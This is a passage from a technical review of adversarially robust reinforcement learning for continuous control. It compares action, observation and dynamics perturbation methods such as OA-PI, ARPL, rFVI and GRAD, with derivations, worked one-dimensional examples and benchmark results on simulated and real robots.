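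The gain in clean return may come partly from better exploration. In the probabilistic model, the agent beat DDPG on Hopper even without added exploration noise, and it lost this advantage when the adversary did not act during data collection. In the noisy model, the changed training rule alone produced most of the gain. Giving the adversary more updates than the agent lowered performance in these experiments, although Schott and colleagues describe this as the usual practice. None of the tests included a worst-case action adversary, so they do not measure the worst-case return that the two models define.

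### Lunar Lander under a gradient attack

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained and tested agents on perturbed actions, but only on one small task, Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft with two engine controls has to touch down on a pad and switch off. They trained PPO agents for 15,000 episodes, perturbing the actions at every step, with seven agents for each of two perturbation budgets. One budget caps the sum of the absolute changes to the two controls at 1 (the ℓ1 norm), and the other caps the Euclidean length of the change at 1 (the ℓ2 norm). Both budgets are large, since each control runs from −1 to 1.

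The attack assumes that actions the policy rarely takes are bad. It follows the gradient of the policy's action distribution towards less likely actions until the action stops changing, then projects the total change back into the budget.

| Agent | Clean return | Return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, ℓ1 attack | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Trained against ℓ1 attack | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Ordinary PPO, ℓ2 attack | 2.21 | 0.60 |
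| Trained against ℓ2 attack | 1.74 | 2.00 |

On this scale, a score above 2.5 means the agent landed with the engines off, a score between 1 and 2.5 means it landed with an engine still running, and a lower score means it crashed or flew out of the frame. Training helps against this attack. Both trained agents score slightly higher with the attack than without it, which suggests that they learned to treat the attack as a normal part of the environment. However, these differences are smaller than the spread between episodes.

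The attack is also weaker than the term "adversarial" implies, because it ignores which actions lead to a crash. The policies are Gaussian, so an action's probability falls in every direction away from the mean. The gradient therefore pushes each action further from the mean, on whichever side it was randomly drawn. Tan and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the finished agents, so the agents' worst-case performance remains unknown.

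### Evaluating a policy against its own best adversary

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* replaces the second player with a calculation. Its method, optimal-adversary-aware policy iteration (OA-PI), trains a critic to satisfy

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_a of E Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ],

where the inner average runs over the actions a′ that the policy would take in the next state s′. WocaR-RL uses the same idea for false observations, but it has to estimate which actions those could provoke. Here the set is known exactly, because it is the box around the policy's own action.

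The paper proves that applying this equation repeatedly leads to the policy's true value against its best action adversary. OA-PI then picks the policy that maximizes the minimum of Q_adv over δ, and a second theorem shows that this never lowers the worst-case value of any state. In a third theorem, the paper claims that repeating the two steps reaches the best of all policies, but the proof swaps the order of the maximum over actions and the minimum over perturbations. The a² example shows that this swap can change the answer when the policy is deterministic, in which case the method can only be expected to find the best deterministic policy.

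The paper adds Q_adv to two standard algorithms. TD3, a successor to DDPG, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. OA-TD3 keeps both critics and adds Q_adv as a third. For each sampled transition, 15 to 20 steps of PGD search for the most harmful δ, which accounts for most of the extra training time. The actor then follows a weighted sum of the gradients from an ordinary critic and Q_adv, with a weight ω between 0.4 and 0.6 on the ordinary critic's gradient. If the two gradients conflict, OA-TD3 removes from each the part that opposes the other. OA-PPO applies the same weighting to PPO's estimate of how good an action was, which becomes ωA(s, a) + (1 − ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ), where A is PPO's usual estimate of the action's advantage over the policy's average.

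Perturbations occur only inside the critic's calculation, not during the training episodes. Q_adv must therefore extrapolate to states that an attack would reach but the policy seldom visits.

In the strongest test, the experimenters trained a new Q_adv for each finished policy and used it to choose the perturbations. Each cell below gives the clean return, then the return under this attack. The perturbation budgets are 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 elsewhere, with actions scaled to [−1, 1].

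| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Probabilistic or noisy model, whichever scored higher | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |
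| PPO | 2,964 / −114 | 4,324 / 1,319 | 3,180 / 1,473 | – |
| PPO with random action noise | 2,760 / 58 | 4,366 / 899 | 3,108 / 1,773 | – |
| OA-PPO | 3,135 / 523 | 4,705 / 1,936 | 3,413 / 2,575 | – |

OA-TD3 has the highest clean return of the TD3 group on every task, so its robustness does not reduce its ordinary performance. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, its lead over the next-best method under the strongest attack is smaller than the reported uncertainty, and it loses about three quarters of its clean return. It does better against smaller perturbations. The Walker2d policy, trained with a perturbation budget of 0.2, has a clean return of 4,725 and still scores 4,099 when the attacker's budget is 0.1.

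The underlying algorithm also strongly affects performance under attack. On Hopper, undefended PPO scores 1,473 under attack, compared with 914 for OA-TD3 and 2,575 for OA-PPO. Tessler and colleagues developed their method on DDPG, so their models' poor results relative to OA-TD3 may partly reflect the difference between DDPG and TD3.

In a small maze where a ball has to roll to a goal, TD3 finds the shortest path, which runs close to the walls, so a slight error in the force causes a collision. OA-TD3 takes a longer path that stays away from the walls.

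### Wrong masses and outside forces

Papers on action robustness often present it as protection against problems well beyond worst-case actions. This idea draws on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper of the same name. They argued that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real ground has more friction than the simulated one, an additional force opposes the robot's motion at the point of contact. By this argument, a policy that withstands every force should also withstand modelling errors.

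In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), Pinto and colleagues train a policy against an adversary that pushes on the body from outside rather than altering the policy's actions. The pushes land at points chosen in advance: the foot of Hopper, both feet of Walker2d, and the torso and feet of HalfCheetah. The policy and the adversary both see the true state and take turns training. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task and found that RARL's policies performed better than the baseline's when torso mass or friction changed, and under most combinations of the two changes.

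| Work | Disturbance in training | Disturbance in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | Forces from a learned adversary | Forces from a new learned adversary; changed mass and friction |
| Tessler and colleagues | Actions from a learned adversary | Random actions; changed mass |
| Tan and colleagues | Actions, from the policy's gradient | The same attack |
| OA-PI | Actions, inside the critic's calculation only | Random actions; actions chosen with a critic |

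Only Tessler and colleagues test the claim directly, by training on disturbed actions and testing on changed masses. Their results support it on most tasks, but the Hopper result is weaker evidence because they chose the settings by how well policies handled changed masses on that task. OA-PI's experiments provide no evidence for or against the claim. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) offers some evidence on the reverse question, whether RARL's training against forces helps with disturbed actions. RARL with a single adversary held up fairly well when random noise disturbed the actions, but training against the worst few of a group of adversaries worked better when a learned adversary disturbed them. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that force training can be unstable, because RARL's adversary can learn faster than the agent and make its disturbances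 too aggressive.

The equivalence is only partial, as a simple case shows. A cart of mass m under a force u accelerates at u/m. If the real cart is 10 percent heavier, it accelerates as if the command were about 9 percent weaker. The noisy model reproduces this exactly with α = 1/11 and an adversary that always outputs zero. If the cart is 10 percent lighter, it accelerates as if the command were about 11 percent stronger. The noisy model can't reproduce this at full throttle, because an average of two permitted commands can't exceed the strongest one.

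The probabilistic model covers even fewer changes to the environment. Tessler and colleagues proved that its solution is also the best policy for the worst of a class of altered environments, all of which give the agent's action its normal outcome with probability at least 1 − α. A heavier robot in a deterministic simulator moves a little differently at every step, so it falls outside this class for any α below 1. The theorem therefore does not explain the better returns with changed masses, which are an experimental finding.

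Physics also limits what an adversary can do to a jointed body through its motors. Hopper's three motors drive its three joints, but the body can also move forwards, move upwards and tilt as a whole. While it is in the air, no torque at a joint can change the path of its centre of mass. RARL's adversary learned to push Hopper backwards in mid-air, which an adversary that controls only the motors cannot do, however large its budget.

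### Why false observations remain a danger

None of these experiments tested false observations. For a deterministic policy without memory, action training could in principle cover those too, provided that Lε_s is no larger than ε_a. A false observation can move each entry of the policy's action by at most Lε_s, so under this condition an action adversary can reproduce anything false observations could do. The policy's worst-case return under action attacks is then also a lower bound on its return under observation attacks.

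Training against disturbed actions does nothing to keep L small, because Q_adv measures the effect of changing the action, and the policy always computes that action from the true state. With the budgets used on Walker2d, 0.2 for actions and 0.05 for observations, L would have to be at most 4. If a false reading within the observation budget can switch one motor from full reverse to full forward, L is at least 40.

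Training against worst-case actions may even raise L, as it raised the gain k in the one-dimensional example. Erdem and Üre's agents did not become more robust to false observations after this training. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to check the condition on the finished policy, for instance with SA-PPO's convex relaxation.

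## Perturbations computed from gradients: two early studies

In 2017, three years before Tan and colleagues' attack on Lunar Lander, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, trained policies on perturbations computed from the policy's own gradient. They were concerned about a simulator whose masses and friction don't match the real robot's, and about an attacker who subtly tampers with a robot, for instance to make it deliver a parcel to him.

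### ARPL: pushing the policy towards large actions

Their method, ARPL, starts from a general model of a physical system:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; p) + ν, with o_t = g(s_t) + ω.

Here p stands for physical parameters such as mass and friction, ν for a displacement of the true state, and ω for an error in the observation o_t. The adversary can change any of these three, but not the executed action a_t. For the state and the observation, the perturbation is

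δ = ε ∇ₛ ‖μ(s)‖²,

where μ(s) is the policy's mean action. Mandlekar and colleagues compute this gradient by backpropagation through the policy network. It points towards states in which the policy would issue larger commands, which they expected to make the body unstable. Unlike SA-PPO's penalty, this loss usually has a usable gradient at the true state, so a single step is enough.

The fast gradient sign method, the standard one-step attack on image classifiers, changes every entry of the input by the same amount. Mandlekar and colleagues kept the full gradient because the entries of a robot's state are different physical quantities. As a result, ε scales the gradient but doesn't cap the size of the perturbation δ, which also depends on the policy. The only limit is that the perturbed state must be valid.

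| Quantity | What ARPL does to it | Highest frequency in training | Results in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Adds δ | 10% of steps | Inverted Pendulum |
| Dynamics parameters | Draws them at random from 50% to 150% of normal, then adds a gradient step | 50% of steps | Inverted Pendulum and Walker; tests with changed mass and friction |
| Observation | Adds δ and leaves the true state alone | Not stated | None |
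| Executed action | Nothing | – | – |

At each time step, ARPL applies a perturbation with probability φ. Over the 2,000 training iterations, φ rises from zero to the highest frequency in the table, increasing every 200 iterations, while ε does not grow. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the policies needed this gradual start to converge.

The one-dimensional system from the start of the report shows how far this can be from a worst case. With u = −kx, the loss is k²x² and the perturbation is δ = 2εk²x. When x is zero, δ is also zero, so the attack never starts. With k = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, x still shrinks to about 1.5 percent of its size at every step under this attack, whereas the worst case with a budget of 1 holds x at 0.9. A walking robot must constantly issue sizeable commands, so the perturbation doesn't vanish, but the loss doesn't direct it towards a fall.

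### What ARPL's tests showed

The four tasks were Inverted Pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared ordinary training, ARPL with random perturbations and ARPL with gradient perturbations. They trained 15 agents of each kind and kept the one with the best learning curve, because the method also produced many poor agents. The results therefore describe ARPL at its best rather than in a typical run.

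The ordinary agent failed easily when gradient perturbations were applied to the pendulum's true state. The agent trained on gradient perturbations did best at the frequencies used in its training, but the agent trained on random perturbations did better at higher frequencies. Under random displacements, the gradient-trained agent continued to perform well at every frequency, while the agent trained on random perturbations got worse as the displacements became more frequent.

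That last result seems odd because the agent trained on random disturbances was outperformed on that same kind of disturbance. ARPL's scaling of perturbations may partly explain this. Random displacements lie between −δ and δ, and δ depends on the policy being tested. In the one-dimensional system, halving k cuts δ to a quarter in the same state. So an agent that reacts less strongly can face smaller disturbances than other agents at the same ε, which makes it look more robust than it is.

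The tests with changed dynamics avoid this problem when the changes are random or set in advance, because then they don't depend on the policy. In these tests, both kinds of ARPL training clearly beat ordinary training. On Walker, both agents also kept their clean return. Across a grid of altered masses and frictions, agents trained with gradient-based perturbations tended to get higher returns than those trained with random ones, but Mandlekar and colleagues thought it unclear whether using the gradient helped substantially. The main gain seems to come from varying the dynamics at all. Mandlekar and colleagues also list better resistance to changed observations as a contribution, but left out those results for lack of space.

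Mandlekar and colleagues suggested a theoretical reason why the training might work. A system is *controllable* if some sequence of commands can bring it to any state. For linear systems, they used a known bound to argue that a controller that needs less effort leaves more room for modelling errors before the system becomes uncontrollable. They measured effort as the mean squared size of the commands. Compared with ordinary training, gradient training on changed dynamics lowered effort from 1.41 to 0.015 on the pendulum and from 15.2 to 8.7 on Walker. Effort rose slightly on HalfCheetah, from 5.6 to 5.9, and more than doubled on Hopper, from 2.2 to 4.6. They concluded that other factors matter too.

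More fundamentally, the argument's bound can't rank two policies for the same Walker, because the distance to an uncontrollable system depends on the machine and not on its controller. Low effort doesn't guarantee robustness either. In the one-dimensional system, k = 0 uses no effort and is the worst choice against actuator errors.

### Planning through a learned model

ARPL's loss does not depend on the state an action leads to. An attacker with a model of the dynamics can predict the next state and choose the perturbation accordingly. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) proposed what they call the first two-step algorithm of this kind. It learns a model of the dynamics, then uses the model to find perturbations that bring the agent closer to a chosen failure state.

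Weng later co-wrote a paper that extends the idea to teams of agents. In it, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, give the two steps in a form that is easy to follow (c-MARL is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning). They collect transitions with both the trained policies and a random policy, so that the model doesn't overfit to the trained behaviour. They then fit a network f by minimizing

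Σ ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖².

Reduced to one agent, their attack solves the following problem at every time step:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_s of d( f(s_t, π(s_t + δ)), s_fail ),

where d is a distance and s_fail is the failure state. The model receives the true state s_t, and only the policy receives the false one. PGD searches for δ by computing the action, predicting the next state, measuring its distance from s_fail and following the gradient back to δ.

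For an action perturbation, the corresponding problem is

min over ‖η‖ ≤ ε_a of d( f(s_t, π(s_t) + η), s_fail ).

The perturbation now enters after the policy, so its gradient passes through f but not through π. An attacker who can read the intended action therefore needs no access to the policy's parameters. The search is also easier than a search over observations, which must pass gradients through the policy network as well and can stall where the network's output barely changes. If f is nearly linear in the action and d measures progress in a fixed direction, the best η within a box shifts every motor command by the maximum allowed amount in the more harmful direction.

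A joint attack would perturb both the observation and the action in one prediction, f(s_t, π(s_t + δ) + η). Under the same linear approximation, the choices of δ and η don't affect each other within a single step, so an attacker could solve for each separately and combine the results.

Weng and colleagues tested their algorithm on four MuJoCo domains: Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, a swimming Fish, Walker and Humanoid. They report that it lowered the agents' performance and drove them into unsafe states much more effectively and efficiently than attacks without a dynamics model. The comparison predates the learned adversaries that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, so it doesn't show that planning beats them. In their abstract, Weng and colleagues present the algorithm as an attack on trained agents and don't mention attacking observations and actions together or training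 policies on the perturbations.

Pham and colleagues also attack already trained policies, perturbing only the agents' observations. They report that their attack cut the team's reward by a factor of up to eight or nine and outperformed the model-free attacks in all the environments they tested. In one run, it flipped an Ant whose legs several agents control, while the other attacks failed to make it fall.

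The experiments suggest that an attacker doesn't need an accurate model or expert knowledge of how the robot fails. On Ant, attacks using a model trained for one pass over 200,000 samples did about as much damage as attacks using one trained for 100 passes over a million. This makes sense if the search depends mainly on getting the direction right and can tolerate errors in the predicted position. Pham and colleagues use the state that followed the lowest reward in the collected data as the failure state. In the multi-agent MuJoCo tasks, this worked at least as well as a failure state chosen by an expert.

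This kind of attack could suit adversarial training because the model describes the environment and not the policy. When the policy changes, a learned adversary has to be retrained, but a planner can search again using the same model and the new policy, as long as the data cover the states that the new policy visits.

The more recent *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack that relaxes the need for access to the policy. The attacker learns a one-step dynamics model from recorded demonstrations, without querying the controller, and computes gradients through a stand-in for the controller. A safety constraint recovered from the demonstrations replaces the failure state. The search still perturbs only observations and restarts at every control step.

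### The worst next step and the worst episode

A *greedy* perturbation does the most harm at the current step, but it may not be part of the sequence that does the most harm over the whole episode. The Bellman equation for a policy under attack, which slides from KTH Royal Institute of Technology (2022) also use, shows the difference. A greedy adversary minimizes only the immediate reward r(s, a), while the worst-case adversary minimizes r(s, a) + γV(s′), where V(s′) includes all the harm it can still do.

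Suppose a cart earns 1 point per step for ten steps as it drives along a ledge, with a drop 25 centimetres to its right. At each step the adversary can give the cart one of two false readings. The first shows an obstacle ahead, so the cart slows down and earns 0.7 points for that step. The second makes the cart appear too far left, so it moves 10 centimetres to the right at full speed and still earns 1 point.

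The greedy adversary always reports an obstacle, because that immediately reduces the cart's reward by 0.3 points, while the other reading doesn't reduce it at all. Over ten steps, the cart loses 3 points. An adversary that plans ahead sends the cart to the right three times. The cart earns full reward for those three steps, then goes over the edge and loses the remaining 7 points. If the episode lasted only four steps, the greedy attack would do more harm, reducing the reward by 1.2 points instead of 1. An adversary that plans by counting lost reward therefore has to look at least five steps ahead before it prefers to send the cart over the edge.

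Looking more than one step ahead with a learned model requires feeding each predicted state back into f, so errors in the model can build up. Pham and colleagues avoid this by searching only one step ahead for the state nearest to failure. If s_fail is the bottom of the drop, every move to the right brings the cart closer to it, and the one-step search finds the fatal sequence. This search can fail when the path to the worst outcome first leads away from it, for instance around a barrier.

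A one-step search can also account for the future by using a critic, but the critic's value estimates must allow for further attacks. An ordinary critic estimates value on the assumption that the cart will read its position correctly at the next step and steer back, so it rates one false move to the right as harmless and leads the attack to choose the obstacle. A critic trained for the worst case, like the ones in WocaR-RL and OA-PI, can give that move a low value because it brings the fall closer. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on controllers with learned world models, includes one attack that aims to change the policy's output and another that aims to lower the estimated value. Changing the action is a particularly weak goal, as Qiaoben (2021) illustrates with an Atari game in which the agent should stay where it is and shoot. An attack that only aims to change that action may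 make the agent move aside, when staying without shooting would be fatal.

The two channels can also reinforce each other over time, even if they don't interact within one step. If an adversary only turns the cart's wheels, the policy sees the drift and steers back. A joint adversary can turn the wheels to the right and report that the cart is still in the middle, so the policy has no reason to correct its course.

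## Robust fitted value iteration: worst cases in closed form

An attacker who plans with a learned model has to search for each perturbation, but calculus gives a formula for the most harmful one if the equations of motion have a convenient form and a worst-case value function scores the next state. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) derived such formulas for perturbed states, actions, observations and model parameters, and trained controllers against all four at once. Their method, robust fitted value iteration (rFVI), is therefore one of the few that train against perturbations of both observations and actions, although it models false observations differently from most methods.

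### The value function in continuous time

In continuous time, the discount factor γ becomes a decay e^(−ρt), and a model gives the rate of change ẋ of the state x instead of the next state. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over u, min over perturbations, of ∫ e^(−ρt) r(x, u) dt,

where u is the action and the integral runs from now to infinity. rFVI needs three assumptions:

- The dynamics have the form ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u. The drift a describes what the system does by itself, and B describes how the motors change its motion. Both can depend on the state in complicated ways, but doubling a command must double its effect.
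- The reward has the form r = q(x) − g(u), where q scores the state and g is a strictly convex cost of acting, so that each state has a single best action.
- The designer knows a and B. Lutter and colleagues consider this reasonable for most rigid-body systems, because engineers can derive the equations from mechanics and measure the masses and lengths.

Over a short time Δt, the controller collects rΔt and the state moves by ẋΔt, so

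V(x) = max min [ rΔt + e^(−ρΔt) V(x + ẋΔt) ].

For small Δt, e^(−ρΔt) is about 1 − ρΔt, and V(x + ẋΔt) is about V(x) + ẋᵀ∇V Δt. Here ∇V is the *value gradient*, which lists how fast the value changes with each coordinate of the state. Subtracting V(x) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero leaves

ρV(x) = max over u, min over perturbations, of [ r(x, u) + ẋᵀ∇V ].

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation for a game with two players.

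### The worst action perturbation

An action perturbation η changes the dynamics to ẋ = a + B(u + η). Substituting this and the reward into the equation gives

ρV = q + aᵀ∇V + max over u of [ uᵀBᵀ∇V − g(u) ] + min over η of ηᵀBᵀ∇V.

No term contains both u and η, so the two players can solve their problems separately, and it doesn't matter who moves first. The order mattered in the a² example from Tessler and colleagues because the reward there depended on the executed action, whereas g here penalizes only the action the controller intended.

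Both players need the same vector, p = Bᵀ∇V. Its entry for a given motor says how much future reward a little more command to that motor would bring. The controller increases its command until the marginal cost equals this benefit, ∇g(u) = p. The adversary wants ηᵀp to be as negative as possible, so it pushes against p as hard as the budget allows. If each motor has a separate limit ε_a, the solution is

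η = −ε_a sign(p).

Lutter and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of η instead, which gives η = −ε_a p/‖p‖. The two formulas agree for systems with one motor, like those in their experiments.

The formula for u is the same with or without an adversary, so the adversary can influence the controller only by changing V. Once V is accurate, an adversary that follows its gradient accounts for long-term effects, which a greedy attack ignores. The worst-case perturbation has a closed form for a given V, but V itself is a neural network that has to be trained.

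### The observation case and its approximation

For observations, Lutter and colleagues leave the controller's input alone and shift the state at which the model computes the motion:

ẋ = a(x + δ) + B(x + δ)u.

The adversary's worst shift in the state is δ = −ε_s z/‖z‖, where z = (∂a/∂x + ∂B/∂x · u)ᵀ∇V measures how strongly a shift in the state would affect the value through the dynamics.

This z depends on u, while the best u depends on B(x + δ) and therefore on δ. To remove this circular dependence, Lutter and colleagues assume that B(x + δ) ≈ B(x) when they solve for the action. They point out that neither player can then react to the other's choice, but argue that the assumption is common in earlier work and that an adversary able to change the dynamics substantially at every step would make the task impossible. The formula for δ also uses the slopes of a and B at x, so it is exact only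 if both are close to linear across the whole budget.

The other two perturbations follow the same pattern.

| Perturbation | Where it enters the model | What the adversary pushes against |
|---|---|---|
| State | Added to ẋ | ∇V |
| Action | Added to u | Bᵀ∇V |
| Observation | a and B at x + δ | (∂a/∂x + ∂B/∂x · u)ᵀ∇V |
| Model parameters θ | a and B at shifted values of θ | (∂a/∂θ + ∂B/∂θ · u)ᵀ∇V |

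### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a system has dynamics ẋ = −0.1x + 0.5u, an action cost of u² and a current value estimate of V(x) = −x², so the target is x = 0. At x = 2, the value gradient is −4 and p is 0.5 × (−4) = −2. The controller solves 2u = −2 to get u = −1, so the state changes at a rate of −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 per unit of time.

With ε_a = 0.2, the adversary adds η = +0.2, so the motor executes −0.8 and the state approaches the target at a rate of only −0.6. For the observation perturbation, z = −0.1 × (−4) = 0.4. With ε_s = 0.5, the worst shift is δ = −0.5, which weakens the drift from −0.2 to −0.15. Together, the two perturbations slow the approach to −0.55.

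The same system shows how this observation perturbation differs from a false reading. Lutter and colleagues write that shifting the state in the model is identical to changing the observed state. If the true state is y = x + δ and the controller sees x, the motion matches, at least while δ stays constant. But training still computes the reward from the reading x instead of the true state y.

Suppose δ stays at +0.5. With the controller above, u = −0.5x, the reading settles at −0.14 and the true state at 0.36. If the controller reacts twice as strongly, the reading improves to −0.08 but the true state worsens to 0.42. Training would select the stronger reaction. This formulation behaves more like another disturbance of the dynamics, and it misses the danger in the report's first one-dimensional example, where strong reactions amplified false readings.

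Lutter and colleagues also assume a controller without memory. They argue that the usual filters for estimating a state from noisy readings can't help, because they can't infer an error that depends on the state. Zhang and colleagues' grid example suggests that other forms of memory might help.

### The link to H-infinity control

Designing controllers for the worst disturbance predates deep reinforcement learning. H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, keeps the energy of the output's deviation below a fixed multiple of the disturbance's energy. Morimoto and Doya turned this into a learning problem in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, where a "disturber" tries to do the most harm and an "actor" responds as well as possible. On a linear inverted pendulum, their algorithms learned the same policy and value function that H-infinity theory gives analytically. On a nonlinear swing-up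 task, their controller coped with changes in the pendulum's weight and friction, while a standard reinforcement-learning controller did not.

Their value function penalizes the disturber for the size of the disturbance, whereas rFVI caps the adversary's perturbation at a fixed size. If the penalty on an action perturbation is c‖η‖², the worst perturbation is −p/(2c). In the example above, c = 5 gives η = 0.2 at x = 2, the same as before, but only 0.1 at x = 1, where rFVI's adversary still uses 0.2. A fixed limit is easier to match to a known actuator error, but the adversary then pushes at full strength even where it gains almost nothing. Lutter and colleagues also extended the formulas to perturbations that don't enter the dynamics linearly, such as changed masses.

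### How rFVI trains

The method builds on a version without an adversary, continuous fitted value iteration (cFVI), which Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Value Iteration in Continuous Actions, States and Time*, introduced. Each round of rFVI has four steps:

1. Take a batch of states.
2. From each one, simulate the model forward, computing the action and all four perturbations from the gradient of the current V.
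3. Add the rewards along the way to the value of the state reached, and average the results over many look-ahead lengths.
4. Fit the value network to these averages.

The method uses no policy network and no adversary network. The value network has the form −(x − x*)ᵀLLᵀ(x − x*), where x* is the target state and L is a matrix that the network outputs, so V is highest at the target even before training. Fitting a network to the averages can still undo a round's progress, and Lutter and colleagues note that the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. In their tests of cFVI on a simple pendulum, the simulation in each round took 0.4 seconds with the shortest look-ahead and 56.4 seconds with the longest.

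All four perturbations act together during training. The parameter perturbations have separate limits, which Lutter and colleagues base on the common assumption that a measured parameter may be wrong by up to 15 percent. For the other three, the direction is worst-case, but a random process varies the size over time. Varying the size keeps the controller from overfitting to a single worst case and gives it a chance to discover good actions.

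The offline variant draws its states from the whole range the system can occupy. The online variant uses the states that recent versions of the controller visited, as most deep reinforcement learning does.

### Tests on real pendulums

The task was to swing a pendulum up from hanging and balance it, using a motor too weak to lift it directly. Lutter and colleagues tested a simple pendulum in simulation only, and tested a cartpole and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with the pendulum at its end, in simulation and on hardware. They compared rFVI with cFVI and with SAC, DDPG and PPO. They trained the last three with and without *domain randomization*, which picks random physical parameters for each training run in the simulator.

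The table gives average rewards (closer to zero is better) and the share of successful runs on the hardware. The rFVI row shows the offline variant, and the last three rows use domain randomization and random starting angles.

| Method | Simulated cartpole | Simulated Furuta | Real cartpole | Real Furuta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rFVI | −27.1 | −41.3 | −74.1 (100%) | −278.0 (100%) |
| cFVI | −24.2 | −27.7 | −143.7 (73%) | −82.1 (100%) |
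| SAC | −24.2 | −28.1 | −296.4 (40%) | −92.3 (100%) |
| DDPG | −27.2 | −32.1 | −318.1 (0%) | −156.7 (100%) |
| PPO | −44.8 | −48.5 | −143.8 (40%) | −80.6 (100%) |

On the real cartpole, rFVI clearly performs best. The main difference between the simulated and real cartpole is friction and play in the cart's drive, which domain randomization didn't vary. rFVI responds to small deviations with large commands, which overcome the friction at once and keep the cart centred. On the real Furuta pendulum, the same strong response makes the arm chatter, because small delays in the control loop make the command flip back and forth. About 90 percent of rFVI's action cost arises while it balances the pendulum, compared with 10 percent for cFVI.

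Lutter and colleagues then attached small weights to the pendulums, or placed the weights on the opposite side to imitate a lighter pendulum. On the Furuta pendulum, rFVI's swing-up hardly changed. With 3 grams added to the 24-gram pendulum, cFVI failed several times before succeeding, and the domain-randomized baselines' trajectories began to spread across the whole range of states. On the cartpole, rFVI failed slightly more often with added weight, because it swung the pendulum up but couldn't always hold it there.

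These tests support robustness to wrong masses and to the flaws of real hardware. None of them applied worst-case observation or action perturbations to the finished controller, so its return under either attack is unknown. Some of the robustness comes from the offline training on every possible state, since cFVI, which trains without an adversary, does about as well as the domain-randomized baselines. Comparing rFVI with cFVI best isolates the effect of the perturbations, and on the unmodified cartpole the difference between them comes from cFVI's failure in 4 of 15 runs.

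The effects of the individual perturbations also can't be separated, because the ablation scales all four budgets together, from zero to the values used in the main experiments. The offline variant learned the task at every setting and lost only a little reward. The online variant failed above 30 percent of the full budgets on the cartpole and above 10 percent on the Furuta pendulum. With a strong adversary, it never discovered balancing, and because the reward penalizes actions, it often learned to do nothing.

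### Stiff controllers and small systems

*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (Lutter, Belousov and colleagues, 2021), a longer account published later that year, discusses the method's weaknesses. Lutter and colleagues call worst-case optimization "a double-edged sword" because the strong reactions that protect against masses that differ from the model's also make the controller sensitive to delays, which the budgets don't cover. They also had to tune the budgets by hand to avoid overly cautious controllers. Even without disturbances, caution raises rFVI's total penalty on the simulated Furuta pendulum to about 1.5 times cFVI's. They suggest, but did not test, learning the budgets from data on the real machine or letting them vary with the state so that the controller is cautious only where it needs to be.

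The method is harder to apply to larger systems. The cartpole and the Furuta pendulum each have four state variables, two positions and two velocities. Walker2d has 17, and Lutter and colleagues accept that nobody can sample the whole range of states in such a system. The online variant doesn't need to, but it is the variant that fails to learn against a strong adversary. Lutter and colleagues propose to improve its exploration by planning action sequences with the model during training. Walking is also difficult because the observation and parameter formulas assume smooth dynamics, and the forces on a body change abruptly when a foot hits the ground.

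All the experiments used the manufacturer's equations of motion. For systems without such equations, Lutter and colleagues suggest learning a model of the required form using neural networks with the laws of mechanics built in. Given V, the action formula needs only B from this model. The observation formula also needs the slopes of a and B, which a learned model can get wrong even when it predicts the motion well.

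## GRAD: one learned adversary for observations and actions

rFVI computes its worst cases from known equations of motion, which in practice has limited it to small, smooth systems. GRAD (game-theoretic response approach for adversarial defense) learns its perturbations by trial and error, so it can also train bodies as large as Humanoid. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, train an agent against a growing collection of adversaries. These can perturb observations, actions or both, but each perturbation may differ only slightly from the one before.

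GRAD appeared at ICLR 2024, following a July 2023 preprint titled *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. Several of the researchers had already worked on PA-AD and WocaR-RL. The adversary that attacks both observations and actions works differently in the two versions. The preprint has tables of returns where the published paper mostly has bar charts, so the numbers below come from the preprint unless stated otherwise.

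### Temporal coupling

An ordinary budget lets the adversary push as hard as it can in one direction and then, one step later, just as hard in the other. Liang and colleagues compare this to a wind that blows hard to the southeast and a moment later to the northwest. They add a second limit, ε̄, on how much the perturbation may change between steps. If p_t is the perturbation at step t, whether of the observation or of the action, the adversary must satisfy

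‖p_t‖ ≤ ε and ‖p_{t+1} − p_t‖ ≤ ε̄.

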